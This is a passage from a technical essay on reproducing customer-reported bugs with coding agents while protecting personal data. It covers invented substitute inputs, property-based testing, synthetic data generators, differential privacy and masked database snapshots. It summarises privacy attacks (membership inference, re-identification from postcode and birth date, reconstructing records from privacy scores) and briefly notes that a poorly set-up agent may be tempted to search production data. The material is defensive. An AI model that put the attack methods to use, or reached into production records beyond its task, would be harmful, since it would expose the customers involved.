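Castro and colleagues illustrate this with a small web server that copies each requested web address into a 20-byte space without checking its length. A long address with a shopper's name, an embarrassing product and a credit card number crashes it. The ordinary Windows XP error report for the crash contained all of these details in a copy of the server's memory. The substitute consisted of the word GET, a space and 21 zero bytes. The condition fixes the first four bytes completely, which reveals 4 × 8 = 32 bits. Each of the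 other 21 bytes can have any of 256 values except a space or a line break:

32 − 21 × log2(254/256) ≈ 32.2 bits

Nearly all of this is the word GET, which every such request contains. The report contains nothing about the shopper except that the address was long.

They also tested the system on real crashes in five programs. The reports revealed 12.2% and 5% of the input for two web servers and less than 2% for the other three programs. For Microsoft Word, the input was a confidential product specification of about 2.5 megabytes, and the report revealed 0.19% of it. Word's text recovery tool extracted 28,295 words from the original document but only three formatting terms from the substitute input. The Word report took 90 seconds to make, and the others took 10 seconds or less.

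A company would probably get worse results with typical business software. Four of the five crashes were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. Such crashes depend mostly on the length of the input, so a solver can replace nearly all the content, but a bug in a tax calculation may depend on many exact amounts.

*Camouflage* (Clause and Orso, 2011) improved the method and applied it to Java programs. A path condition is often stricter than it has to be. Suppose a program checks whether x or y is greater than 5. If x is 6, the program doesn't evaluate y, and an ordinary path condition requires x to be greater than 5. But the program would take the same branch if only y were greater than 5. Camouflage records the looser requirement, which gives the solver more values to choose from. It also has the solver avoid the original values wherever possible.

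Clause and Orso tested the tool on 170 failing inputs for 20 faults, including one in the address book of an email program. All 170 substitutes reproduced the original failure, and each took less than ten minutes to produce. The substitutes revealed between about 2% and 60% of the information in the originals. Clause and Orso considered even the most revealing ones safe to send, because the information left in them was mostly structure, such as the quotation marks around a value.

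Their main example shows why a solver is useful for customer records. A program wrongly rejects some valid Discover credit cards, which start with 65. Delta debugging can't shorten a card number, because a valid one must have 16 digits. Changing digits at random doesn't work well either, because most of the results fail the checksum. A solver treats the checksum as one more requirement and finds a different valid number. International bank account numbers have check digits too, so the same would apply to a bug that depends on the iban column.

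*kb-anonymity* (Budi, Lo and colleagues, 2011) extends the idea from single inputs to whole datasets that a company wants to give to outside developers. It starts with k-anonymity, a masking standard under which each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others, and adds the requirement that the program behave the same way on the new records as on the originals. Ordinary masking doesn't guarantee that. If an export fails on the surname Villavicencio-Ordóñez and a masking tool replaces it with Smith, the masked data no longer reproduces the bug.

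Their prototype worked on three open-source programs, but the model seems a poor fit for a bug that affects one person. With k set to 5, five customers' records would presumably have to crash the export in the same way, and the company may have only one such customer. More broadly, anonymised data may no longer trigger the failure, so Masserini, Ginelli and colleagues (2024) studied how five privacy techniques affect the reproduction of 19 bugs in 17 Android apps.

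### What an invented value still reveals

The invented surname contains none of the customer's letters, but it shows that the original probably had at least 21 bytes and a multi-byte character at the limit. By Castro and colleagues' measure, this reveals very little information. The condition limits the 21st byte to 64 of 256 possible values, which reveals 2 of the 184 bits in a 23-byte surname.

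Castro and colleagues acknowledge that this measure treats every string of bytes as equally likely. Real surnames are not distributed that way. Suppose only one of the company's 50,000 customers satisfies the condition. The condition then supplies all of the about 15.6 bits needed to single out one person among 50,000. Anyone who can search the customer table could use it as a query and find customer 48213.

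In practice this leak is minor, because a person who can search the customer table can already see the record, and a contractor who can read only the repository learns just that some customer probably had a long surname with an accent. The risk grows when the condition describes something sensitive or publicly known. A test for a 109-year-old patient in a particular village may identify a real person even if every name is fictional. The agent should then look for a less specific value that still triggers the bug, such as any age over 99.

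A substitute also leaks more about the customer when the agent follows the original run more literally. A tool that traces the decoder byte by byte would record that the customer's surname had 17 one-byte characters, then a two-byte character, then the start of another. A substitute that matches this pattern, such as seventeen "a"s followed by "éé", shows exactly where the accents were. The shorter condition above reveals less because it describes only what causes the failure.

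Several tests based on the same person can reveal more together than each does alone. *kbe-anonymity* (Lucia, Lo and colleagues, 2012) identified a similar risk for companies that release test data for successive versions of a program, because someone can compare the releases and infer private information. If customer 48213 reports three bugs in three years and each test includes the customer number, a reader can link the bugs and combine the conditions that triggered them. An invented record should therefore have an invented customer number.

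### What coding agents can do by themselves

An agent can often reproduce a bug without seeing the failing input. In *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025) gave an agent human-written bug reports and the contents of the faulty files for 80 bugs from Google's internal tracker that developers had already fixed. A test counted as plausible if it failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix.

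The agent produced a plausible test for 28% of the bugs. LIBRO, an earlier method that prompts a model for several tests without running it as an agent, did so for 10%. About two thirds of the agent's plausible tests were identical or equivalent to the developers' tests. Google's automatic repair system found plausible fixes for 30% more bugs when given the agent's tests.

This experiment is from early 2025, and current models are much stronger, so 28% is probably far below what an agent could achieve now. But it showed that a written report and the code are sometimes enough to reproduce a bug. However, Google's internal tracker mostly excludes complaints from end users, so the people who wrote these reports may have described the problem more precisely than the support worker in the invoice example.

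Newer agents often work out a bug's cause before they write the test. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReProAgent*, divide the task into finding the faulty code, analysing the root cause, planning the test and writing it. They chose this order to get better tests, but it should also help privacy, because an agent that knows the cause can invent the input.

Agents find it harder to reproduce a bug when they first have to recreate the circumstances in which it appears. In *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026), a general browser agent reproduced between 30.92% and 40.63% of bugs in web interfaces. The agent could use live pages, but it did not first reconstruct the situation in the report or prepare what the attempt would need. It also had no safeguards for attempts that were blocked or left incomplete. An agent without the right setup has a reason to look in production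 for the account that had the problem. It would have less need to do so if the ticket stated the customer's settings, such as the export format.

A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code usually reproduces the reported bug. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) describes a tool that reproduced 75 bugs in the software around AI agents, and manual inspection confirmed 74 of them. In the paper's comparison, general-purpose tools reproduced at most 13.78% of the bugs, so an agent may need special preparation for unusual software.

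None of these experiments asked an agent to replace a real customer's record with an invented one. The closest is *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small agent that runs on a company's own computers and sometimes asks a stronger model on the internet for advice. The agent's questions tended to include names from the private code. For the training data, another model rewrote such questions to describe each private item by its role, for example "a cache key for one user". The researchers kept a rewritten question only if it contained fewer private names and the agent still fixed the bug when it continued from the same point with the stronger model's new answer.

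The trained agent disclosed an average of 1.20 private names per question, down from 4.42 before training, and it asked for advice more often. Instructing the untrained agent to protect private details made it ask less often but did not reduce what it disclosed per question. With a different advising model, the trained agent solved 40.6% of the tasks, while an agent trained without the check on the repair solved only 22.4%.

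An agent could apply the same double check to a fixture, accepting an invented record only if it contains none of the customer's values and the test still fails with the original error. Both checks are easy to automate, although a setting such as "fixed" needs an exception. They would catch copied values but not information that someone could infer, a limitation that Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge for their own measure.

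An agent can write a script to shrink the failing input, work out from the code what condition triggers the bug, invent a value that meets it and check the result without much help, but it is less clear that it can tell when to give up. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) notes that it is hard to tell when an agent's attempt to reproduce a bug has truly failed. If an invented customer record doesn't trigger the bug, the agent may conclude that only the real one will, when it has actually overlooked part of the condition.

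### Hard cases

Some bugs can be reproduced only with many linked rows. For example, a refund may be wrong only when a customer used one voucher for two orders and returned part of the second. If ddmin removes the customer but keeps the orders, the database rejects the test data and the run can't test for the bug. Many such runs slow the process. When Zeller and Hildebrandt shrank a C program that crashed a compiler, two tests cut it from 755 characters to 188, but cutting it to 77 took another 731 tests, largely because most deletions left invalid C. For 1,000 rows, the worst case is about a million runs, or more than 11 days at one second each.

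The agent can avoid most of this by removing a customer together with all their orders before simplifying the remaining orders. It must also replace linked values consistently, so that each order still belongs to the right invented customer. Even then, an unusual series of dates and amounts may identify a customer to someone who knows what that customer bought. The agent should change those too, unless the bug depends on them.

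Bugs that depend on timing are also difficult because the same input fails only sometimes. For example, two requests may have to arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. If ddmin removes an irrelevant column and the bug happens not to appear in that run, it could wrongly conclude that the column is needed. Castro and colleagues mention a bug of this kind that appears in 60% of replays. Running each test ten times would almost always be enough to catch it, since the chance of missing it every time is about 1 in 10,000. But repeating tests is impractical for a bug that appears once in 10,000 runs. The customer's personal details are usually irrelevant to the timing, so the agent can start with an invented customer and concentrate on the order of events.

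The amount of data can also cause a bug. Zeller and Hildebrandt found that the programming tool FLEX crashed on 2,121 or more consecutive characters without a line break. After 494 tests, ddmin had reduced the input to 2,122 characters, and it needed more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more. Someone who suspects that length is the problem can type one letter 2,121 times. Similarly, if a report becomes too slow with five million invoices, a synthetic data generator can produce enough invoices to reproduce the problem without the real ones.

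When the program gives a wrong answer instead of crashing, the path condition may not be enough. Suppose a rounding error makes an invoice total one cent too low. The program takes the same path for many invoices with correct totals, so the solver could easily return one of those. The agent first has to turn the complaint into an automatic check, for example that the total equals the sum of the lines, and then look for an invented invoice that fails it.

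A few bugs depend on one exact value. If a program treats the surname Null as missing data, the test has to contain "Null". This is harmless as long as the rest of the record is fictional, because many people have that surname. Needing one person's tax number would be a problem. But if no other number seems to trigger the bug, the agent should question its diagnosis, because software rarely treats a single tax number differently unless someone has written it into the code or a list.

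The hardest bugs are those whose cause nobody knows. If the real row fails reliably on a test machine, delta debugging can still shrink it, because it doesn't require understanding the bug. If the row doesn't fail there, the cause may be a setting, another customer's data or the load on the server, and the row would be useless as a regression test. Developers may then have to investigate with real data in a restricted copy of the production system. They can keep the data there, outside the repository, until they know enough to invent a customer with the same problem.

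## How well does synthetic data replace real records?

Synthetic data, meaning records generated by rules or a model, replaces real records well in most tests. Simple rules are usually enough for a regression test, and they can't expose customers because they don't use customer data. A model fitted to a real table imitates a whole customer base more closely, but it can expose people in that table and often loses the rare values that cause bugs.

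### Factories and fake names

A factory is a function that builds a complete record from default values and lets each test override the ones that matter. In the invoice example, a test could create its customer in one line:

`customer = make_customer(surname="a" * 19 + "\u00e9", export_format="fixed")`

The other 22 columns get harmless defaults. If the developers add a column to the customer table, they update the factory once instead of editing every saved row. A factory suits regression tests, because the developer already knows what causes the bug. It is poor at finding new bugs, because it only uses values its author thought of.

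Libraries such as Faker add variety by returning a different made-up name, address or card number on each call. They are easy to use with factories. For example, factory_boy's *Source code for factory.faker* shows how to generate a name with `factory.Faker('name')`.

Faker generates American names unless the developer asks for another language or country. The ten sample names in its documentation include Adaline Reichel and Wellington Koelpin II. None has an accented letter, and the longest surname, Vandervort, has 10 letters. Short names without accents don't trigger the invoice bug, so the export would probably pass a test with thousands of them. Spanish names would include accents, but few Spanish surnames are long enough and have the accent in exactly the right place.

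Fake names do find some bugs. Another of the ten samples is Lexi O'Conner, and an apostrophe can break a badly written database query.

### Searching for inputs that fail

A property-based test tries many generated inputs instead of a few chosen ones. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* that the developer writes a property that must hold for every valid input, a generator that produces inputs, and an oracle that checks each result. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, tries 100 inputs by default. When an input fails, Hypothesis shrinks it to a simpler one that still fails, much as delta debugging reduces a customer record.

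This test would find the invoice bug, if `shorten` is the function that contains the faulty line:

```python
letters = st.characters(categories=["L"], max_codepoint=0x17F)
long_names = st.text(letters, min_size=11).filter(
    lambda s: len(s.encode("utf-8")) > 20)

@given(long_names)
def test_shorten(surname):
    shorten(surname)
```

The first line allows 245 letters of the Latin alphabet, of which 52 take one byte and 193 take two. The filter keeps only surnames longer than 20 bytes. The developer has to add it because the export counts bytes, while Hypothesis' length settings count characters (strictly, Unicode code points), according to its *Strategies Reference*.

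If Hypothesis picked the letters evenly, byte 21 would be the second half of a letter in about 44% of these surnames, and each of those would crash the export. A run of 100 surnames would almost certainly include one. Hypothesis then looks for a shorter surname that also crashes the export. The shortest possible has 11 letters, with one letter taking one byte and the other ten taking two bytes each. The first ten letters fill 19 bytes, so the cut splits the eleventh. The result doesn't look like a real name, and the developer can add it to the test as a fixed example that runs every time.

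This oracle only detects crashes, so a version of `shorten` that always returned an empty name would pass. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a sorted list is in order, which a function that loses half the list can also pass. A better test of the export would check that the shortened name is the beginning of the original and no shorter than necessary.

alexwlchan's *Another example of why strings are terrible* describes a similar bug in real software. A function converted text to lower case and then checked its length. The check failed when Hypothesis tried the Turkish letter İ, which becomes two characters in lower case.

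Random search is weaker when a bug needs several particular characters in a row. *Better heuristics for generating weird unicode strings* (Zac-HD, 2021) gives combining accents and composite emoji as examples. To improve the odds, Hypothesis sometimes tries strings from a fixed list. In December 2025 its developers added `__dict__` and `__proto__`, which have special meanings in Python and JavaScript. The generator also has to follow the data's rules. A random bank account number, for example, would usually fail check-digit validation before it reached the code under test.

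Coding agents can write property-based tests. Naziri and colleagues had an agent write them for ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. They filed 180 bug reports from the results. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the models' training data ended. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected three, and had not yet answered the rest. For 78% of the tests, the program's documentation stated the property being tested. The agent found the bugs without any customer data, though these programs are not business applications.

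Generated inputs also help when an agent writes both the fix and the test. An agent that can see a saved fixture might write a fix that works only for that fixture. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) points out that nobody can fit a program to samples that don't exist until the test runs.

### Models fitted to a real table

Some tests need a large table with realistic combinations of values, for example to check a sales report or find a slow query. Developers can fit a statistical model to the real table and let it generate new rows. A common choice is the Gaussian copula, which learns the shape of each column separately from the relationships between columns. For a company with 1,000 customers and the columns balance_due and credit_limit, it works like this:

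1. Turn each value into a rank between 0 and 1. A customer with the 900th-lowest balance gets 0.90. If the same customer has the 840th-lowest credit limit, that becomes 0.84.
2. Turn each rank into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Here 0.90 becomes 1.28 and 0.84 becomes 0.99.
3. Do this for every customer, then calculate the correlation between the two converted columns. Suppose it is 0.7.
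4. Draw a new pair of points at random from two bell curves with that correlation, for example 0.50 and 0.80.
5. Reverse the first two steps. The points become the ranks 0.69 and 0.79, so the new customer gets a balance higher than 69% of the real ones and a credit limit higher than 79%.

PETsARD's *Gaussian Copula*, a page of software documentation, gives the first two steps as u = rank / n and z = Φ⁻¹(u), where Φ⁻¹ converts u into a point on the bell curve. If the last step looks up the real balance at the invented customer's rank, the invented customer gets a real customer's exact balance. SDV, a Python library, avoids this by fitting a smooth curve to each column.

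Columns of categories need an extra rule. The one in rsdv's *getting started* guide gives each category a share of the range from 0 to 1 in proportion to its frequency. If 97% of customers use the spreadsheet format and 3% use the fixed-width one, ranks up to 0.97 mean "spreadsheet" and the rest mean "fixed-width".

CTGAN, introduced in *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (2019), trains two neural networks against each other. One generates rows, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. CTGAN also uses two techniques that suit business data. It encodes each number relative to a peak in its column's distribution, which helps if balances cluster around the prices of a few plans, and it adjusts the training so that the network also learns rare categories.

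Fitted models are useful for bugs that depend on volume or on common combinations of values, but less useful when the data must obey exact rules. A copula can reproduce the correlation between an invoice's total and its line items without making the items add up to the total, so a test may fail only because the data is impossible.

If the model treats the surname column as categories, it can generate a customer called Villavicencio-Ordóñez, which reproduces the bug by copying the real customer's name. Having Faker fill in the surnames instead removes the real name, but the data then no longer reproduces the bug.

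### What a fitted model reveals

Synthetic rows don't correspond one-to-one to real people, and sellers often present this as proof of privacy. *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020; published at USENIX Security in 2022) was the first quantitative test of that claim. It used membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the data used to train the model that generated the synthetic rows. Simply being in the records of a hospital or a debt collector is sensitive information.

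In an experiment by Stadler and colleagues, the attacker knew the target's record and had 10,000 other records from the same population. The attacker trained copies of the generator on data with and without the target's record, then trained a classifier to distinguish the output of the two kinds of copy. The researchers scored protection from 0 (as bad as publishing the real table) to 1 (the synthetic table gave the attacker no help).

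Five people chosen at random had scores close to 1, but most of the five chosen for their unusual records scored much lower. With CTGAN, one hospital patient scored below 0.005. Customer 48213's record would be unusual too, and bugs that affect only one customer often involve such records.

Many companies rely on a less demanding check, the distance to the closest record. It measures how much each synthetic row differs from the most similar row in the training data, adding up the differences across all columns, and does the same for rows from real people who were not in the training data. The synthetic table passes if its rows are no closer to the training data than those real rows are.

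*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a synthetic table can pass this check and still leak. The study generated more than 10,000 tables using three older generators and three public datasets. Every table passed in seven of the nine combinations, but attacks worked equally well on tables that passed and tables that failed. In the one combination where all 1,000 training records were attacked, the attack had clear success against 200 and strong success against 54.

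In the clearest example, only one person in an American census table had "Holland-Netherlands" as the country of birth. When CTGAN trained on a table that included this person, 92% of its synthetic tables contained the value, compared with none when it trained without them. Anyone who sees the value in a synthetic table therefore knows that the person was in the real one. The distance check misses this because one matching column out of 15 hardly changes the total distance. A rare surname could reveal a customer's presence in the same way.

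Similarity-based privacy checks can even help an attacker. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, repeatedly generated tables and used the privacy scores as hints to reconstruct 78% to 100% of the unusual training records. Five of the 12 vendors they examined relied on such checks without differential privacy, the mathematical guarantee described below. The attack requires continuing access to the generator and its scores. A colleague who finds one synthetic seed file in a repository would not have that access, but could still spot a rare value.

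Membership attacks are a better test than distances, but they take a lot of computation. With the older methods, Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of the generator for each person they attacked. *ReMIA* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs less computation. Researchers also know less about databases with several linked tables, such as customers and their orders. According to *Finding Connections* (2026), earlier attacks had not managed to exploit the links. This reflects a gap in the research and is weak evidence that linked tables are safe.

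*Position* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) concludes that privacy is a claim about what an attacker could infer, so whoever makes the claim has to support it with evidence. A company can often avoid having to do this by generating test data from rules that don't use the customer table.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a model's output. Imagine two tables that are identical except for one customer. For any possible result, the guarantee is:

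P(result with the customer) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the customer) + δ

In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. At an ε of 0.1, including a customer's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at 10 it is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. Synthetic data generators provide the guarantee by adding random noise while they learn from the real table.

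The formula also shows why such a generator can't be expected to reproduce one customer's bug. Suppose a generator would never produce the surname Villavicencio-Ordóñez without customer 48213's record. The right-hand side is then δ, so even with the record, the generator can produce the name with at most that tiny probability. Another surname might happen to trigger the crash, but if 1% of synthetic tables would contain one without the customer's record, at most about 2.7% would contain one with it at an ε of 1.

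The software has to implement the guarantee correctly. Stadler and colleagues tested two existing programs at an ε of 0.1, which should have given every person a protection score above 0.89. Two of the five unusual hospital patients scored below 0.1. The programs had read the range of each numerical column and the list of categories directly from the real data, a step the guarantee did not cover. After Stadler and colleagues corrected this, most of the patients had the promised protection.

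The noise makes the data less accurate. Stadler and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a hospital patient's risk of death on a five-level scale and tested them on real patients:

| Data used to train the classifier | Accuracy with 1,000 records | Accuracy with 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic, without differential privacy (BayNet) | 68.0% | 68.9% |
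| Synthetic, with differential privacy at an ε of 10 (PrivBayes) | 62.0% | 68.4% |

With 1,000 records, accuracy under even this weak guarantee was six percentage points lower than with synthetic data that had no guarantee, and about ten points lower than with real records. With 5,000, the guarantee made almost no difference. Newer generators may do better. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) reports that a differentially private generator called AIM produced behavioural health data with high utility.

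A loss of accuracy matters less in software testing than in medical research, because a slow query is still slow if the average balance in the test data is slightly wrong. A company that wants to check synthetic data for leaks can copy a control from *CoRTeC* (2026), which substitutes 900 real training rows for synthetic ones to test whether its attacks detect the leak.

### Asking a language model for test data

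A coding agent can also write synthetic records from a one-sentence instruction. The risk of exposing real data depends on whether the agent has real rows in its conversation.

Synthetic data may copy parts of the real records it replaces. In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 32, 64 or 128 rows from each of 35 public datasets and had them generate the same number of new ones. Their attack tried to tell the rows a model had seen from other real rows by counting the character changes needed to turn each real row into the nearest synthetic one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the attack averaged 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini. In the 20 runs where the attack worked best for each model, the averages were 0.97 and 0.60.

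The models leaked more when they had fewer examples. In a separate experiment with a model trained on the table, longer strings of digits also leaked more. Both results suggest a higher risk of leakage when an agent has read one customer's row, including a bank account number, and has to write ten more like it. Nobody tested the case of a single example row, and newer models may behave differently. The developer can easily avoid the risk by giving the agent the column names, types and rules instead of a row.

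Even without real records in its conversation, a model can reproduce personal data from its training. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models for 6,000 test cases each. Each model first wrote a function that handled personal data, such as a sign-up form, and then wrote unit tests for it. The researchers collected the names, addresses, passwords and other values in the tests, used another model to remove obvious placeholders, and searched GitHub for the rest. They kept values with 1 to 100 matches, and two researchers read the matching code to judge whether each value belonged to a real person.

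They confirmed an average of 105.7 values for the three GPT models and 79.5 for the two DeepSeek models, or 17.6 and 13.3 per thousand requested test cases. The models did not write all the requested tests, and the rates per thousand tests written were about 29 and 19. Of the 105.7 values for the GPT models, 54.7 were in a category that covers passwords, keys, account names and card numbers, and 45.7 were names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers and birth dates.

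These rates are probably higher than a current agent would produce in ordinary work. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts contained realistic templates and fragments to steer them away from names like "John Doe". Without those cues, the method recovered only 57.7% of the leaks. A match on GitHub also doesn't prove the model memorised the value, since a name or birth date can match by coincidence. But Ge and colleagues call their count a lower bound, because some of the original code may have disappeared from GitHub. A developer can't tell whether a value was invented or memorised, so an agent should not make up contact details freely.

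### The oddities of production

Developers often object that production data contains values nobody would think to invent, such as a birth date of 1 January 1900 that really means "unknown", or a phone number with a note typed after it. Companies that sell fitted generators or masking tools have a commercial interest in this argument, because they sell resemblance to real data. Zhao and colleagues note that synthetic data vendors emphasise statistical fidelity. But others with less to gain also support the argument, such as Serokell, which recommends that agents inspect real data for edge cases.

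The objection is fair when a test data factory names every customer Test User, but it is a weaker argument for buying a fitted model, which may lose the oddities or add new ones. In Stadler and colleagues' hospital data, the average accommodation charge was between 9,000 and 11,000 dollars. In BayNet's synthetic tables it was between 218,000 and 232,000, largely because the model had to take the possible range of charges from other data. Giving the model the exact range from the real data reduced the error from 215,000 to 9,000 dollars, but unusual patients lost much of their privacy protection.

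Property-based tests can find oddities that production doesn't contain yet. The generator in the invoice example would have found the crash before any customer with a long accented surname signed up. To learn what production does contain, a developer can ask the database for summaries instead of rows:

`SELECT max(octet_length(surname)), count(*) - count(phone) FROM customer`

A summary of the real records can give the length of the longest surname in bytes and the number of customers without a phone number, so the developer can make the generator cover both. A summary can still describe one person if a count is very small, but it reveals far less than a row. When a customer hits an unexpected bug, the developer can add its cause to the generator as a new rule so that later tests cover it.

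Synthetic data can still miss oddities that nobody has thought to count. Some bugs will therefore appear only with production data, which is the best argument for keeping a masked copy of it.

### Values that belong to nobody

An invented value can belong to a real person by accident. An address such as maria.garcia at a popular email provider almost certainly has an owner, who could receive an invoice if a test sends real email by mistake. Hypothesis warns that the web addresses it generates could in theory be fetched. The sample output in Faker's *Language en_US* includes the card number 6011346428752423, which passes the standard checksum and could be someone's real card number.

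For several kinds of data, standards bodies, telephone regulators and payment companies have set aside values that nobody can own or use:

| Data | Safe value | Who sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Any name at example.com, example.org or example.net | The internet's standards body |
| US phone number | 555-0100 to 555-0199, in any area code | The North American numbering authority |
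| UK mobile number | 07700 900000 to 07700 900999 | Ofcom, the UK regulator |
| Payment card | 4242 4242 4242 4242 | Stripe, a payment provider, for its test system |
| IP address | 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255 | The internet's standards body |

Developers can build these values into their generators. In Hypothesis, `st.emails(domains=st.just("example.com"))` produces varied email addresses, all at that safe domain. A project's instruction file can also require agents to use the values in the table. Reviewers and automatic checks can then flag any email address outside the three example domains for review.

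Surnames, birth dates and street addresses have no such reserved values. A common name is harmless alone, but a full name with a plausible street and birth date might match a real person. The agent can prevent this by making at least one part plainly impossible, such as "1 Example Street, Testville". The surname in the invoice test, nineteen "a"s and an "é", already meets this condition.

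## How safe is a masked copy of the production database?

A masked copy is much safer for a coding agent to work with than production, but it is rarely anonymous. Someone who knows a few facts about a customer can often find that customer's row even without a name in it. Masking also destroys many of the odd values that developers wanted from production.

### Making a masked snapshot

A masked snapshot is a masked copy of all or part of the production database as it was at one moment. Making one takes five steps:

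1. Find the personal columns. A developer goes through every table and marks the columns that contain direct identifiers, quasi-identifiers or free text. Column names help, but the developer also has to look at some values, because a column called "reference" may be full of email addresses.
2. Choose a subset. Few tests need all 50,000 customers, and a smaller copy exposes fewer people. The difficulty is foreign keys, columns that refer to a row in another table. Every invoice contains a customer_id, and the database rejects an invoice whose customer doesn't exist. The script therefore picks, say, 500 customers, then all their invoices, then the products on those invoices. It has to stop there. If it also collected every other invoice for the same products, it would soon have copied most of the customers.
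3. Transform the values. The script should run on a machine as well protected as production, since it handles real data.
4. Check the result. Every foreign key must still point to an existing row, and the software must run. The developer should also search the copy for email addresses and account numbers taken from production. A match probably means that a rule missed something.
5. Load the copy into the development database and delete the intermediate files. If the script used a secret key, neither developers nor agents should be able to read it.

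### Six ways to change a value

A script could apply six different techniques to the row of customer 48213:

| Column | Real value | Technique | Masked value | What it keeps for tests | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| support_notes | "Paid late, death in family" | Deletion | (empty) | Only the column | Nothing |
| surname | Villavicencio-Ordóñez | Substitution | Reichel | A plausible name, without the original length or accents | Nothing, if the choice is random |
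| credit_limit | 3,500 | Shuffling | 800 | The column's exact values and their frequencies | Every real value, usually on the wrong row |
| date_of_birth | 14 March 1961 | Generalisation | 1 January 1961 | Approximate age | The birth year |
| customer_id | 48213 | Keyed hashing | 7c1e94d2a05b | Links between tables | Which records belong to the same person |
| account_number | 30418825 | Format-preserving encryption | 71960342 | Length, digits and uniqueness | The number itself, to anyone with the key |

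Shuffling moves values between rows, so it breaks the relationship between columns. A customer may end up with a balance far above their credit limit. Shuffling also doesn't hide a rare value, such as the surname Villavicencio-Ordóñez.

Keyed hashing gives each customer an alias. An ordinary hash, like the ones Git uses, barely protects a customer number, because anyone can hash every number from 1 to 50,000 and compare the results. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation:

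alias = HMAC(key, customer_id)

The customer gets the same alias in the customer table, the invoices and the support tickets, so the records still fit together. *Testing software in age of data privacy* (Taneja, Grechanik and colleagues, 2011) lists this consistency as a basic requirement for test data. The alias must also be long enough to avoid duplicates. If the script shortened it to eight digits, about 12 pairs among 50,000 customers would share an alias, and the database would reject the duplicates.

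Format-preserving encryption turns an eight-digit account number into another eight-digit number, and never turns two different numbers into the same one. One method, FF1, splits the digits into two halves. In each of ten rounds, it computes a number from one half using the key, adds it to the other half, drops any extra digits and swaps the halves. Anyone with the key can reverse the process. For an international bank account number, the script also has to recalculate the check digits, or the software will reject the result.

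The US standards agency NIST approved FF1 and a similar method, FF3, in 2016. Researchers later found attacks on both that work when a column has few possible values. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin and Mouha, 2025), the second draft of a revised standard, removed FF3 and kept FF1 only for data with at least a million possible values, up from a hundred in the 2016 edition. Dworkin and Mouha explain that NIST first tried to repair FF3, but another researcher found a weakness that also affected the repaired version. NIST's *Block Cipher Techniques* (2017), a list last updated in November 2025, still showed the revision as a draft and the 2016 edition as final, but a company choosing a method now should follow the draft.

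The new minimum rules out FF1 for several columns in the invoice example. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, which is enough, but the last four digits of a card have only 10,000 and a birth date has only about 25,000.

### Why removing names isn't enough

Dworkin and Mouha warn in a footnote that masking a database, by encryption or any other method, doesn't necessarily stop someone from re-identifying the people in it. The main reason is that ordinary facts become rare in combination.

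Suppose a snapshot contains no names, email addresses or account numbers but keeps exact birth dates and postcodes. Customer 48213 shares a postcode with 79 other customers. There are about 25,000 possible birth dates, which covers 68 years. If birth dates are evenly spread, the expected number of others with the same postcode and birth date is:

79 / 25,000 ≈ 0.003

The chance that nobody else has this pair is about 99.7%, so a neighbour who knows the customer's birthday and age could find the row and read the balance and credit limit.

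*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's estimate from 2000 that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

A unique match may still be wrong, because the neighbour may not be a customer and the row may belong to someone else in the postcode with the same birth date. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) built a statistical model to estimate how likely a match is to be correct when the data covers only part of a population. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. With only gender, marital status, birth date and postcode, their online tool put the chance at 86%, according to TechCentral.ie. These estimates assume an attacker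 who knows every detail correctly, so a real attacker would often do worse.

### k-anonymity and its limits

The usual response is k-anonymity, which requires every row to have the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. In PostgreSQL, this query returns the k of a customer table whose quasi-identifiers are birth date and postcode:

`SELECT min(n) FROM (SELECT count(*) AS n FROM customer GROUP BY date_of_birth, postcode) AS g`

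For the snapshot above, it would almost certainly return 1. If the script kept only the birth year, customer 48213 would share a birth year and postcode with about 1.2 others on average. If it kept only the decade, the average would be about 12. Some groups would still be too small, and the script would have to merge or delete them.

No single value of k is right for every company, but public bodies have set thresholds for releasing data. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a paper on medical AI, takes its threshold from the US health agency CMS, which suppresses figures about fewer than 11 patients. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09 from the privacy commissioner of Ontario. The two thresholds are nearly the same, because a random guess among 11 people has a 1/11 chance of being right, or about 0.09. Taneja and colleagues calculate that an attacker who kept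 guessing would need (k + 1)/2 guesses on average, which is six for a group of 11.

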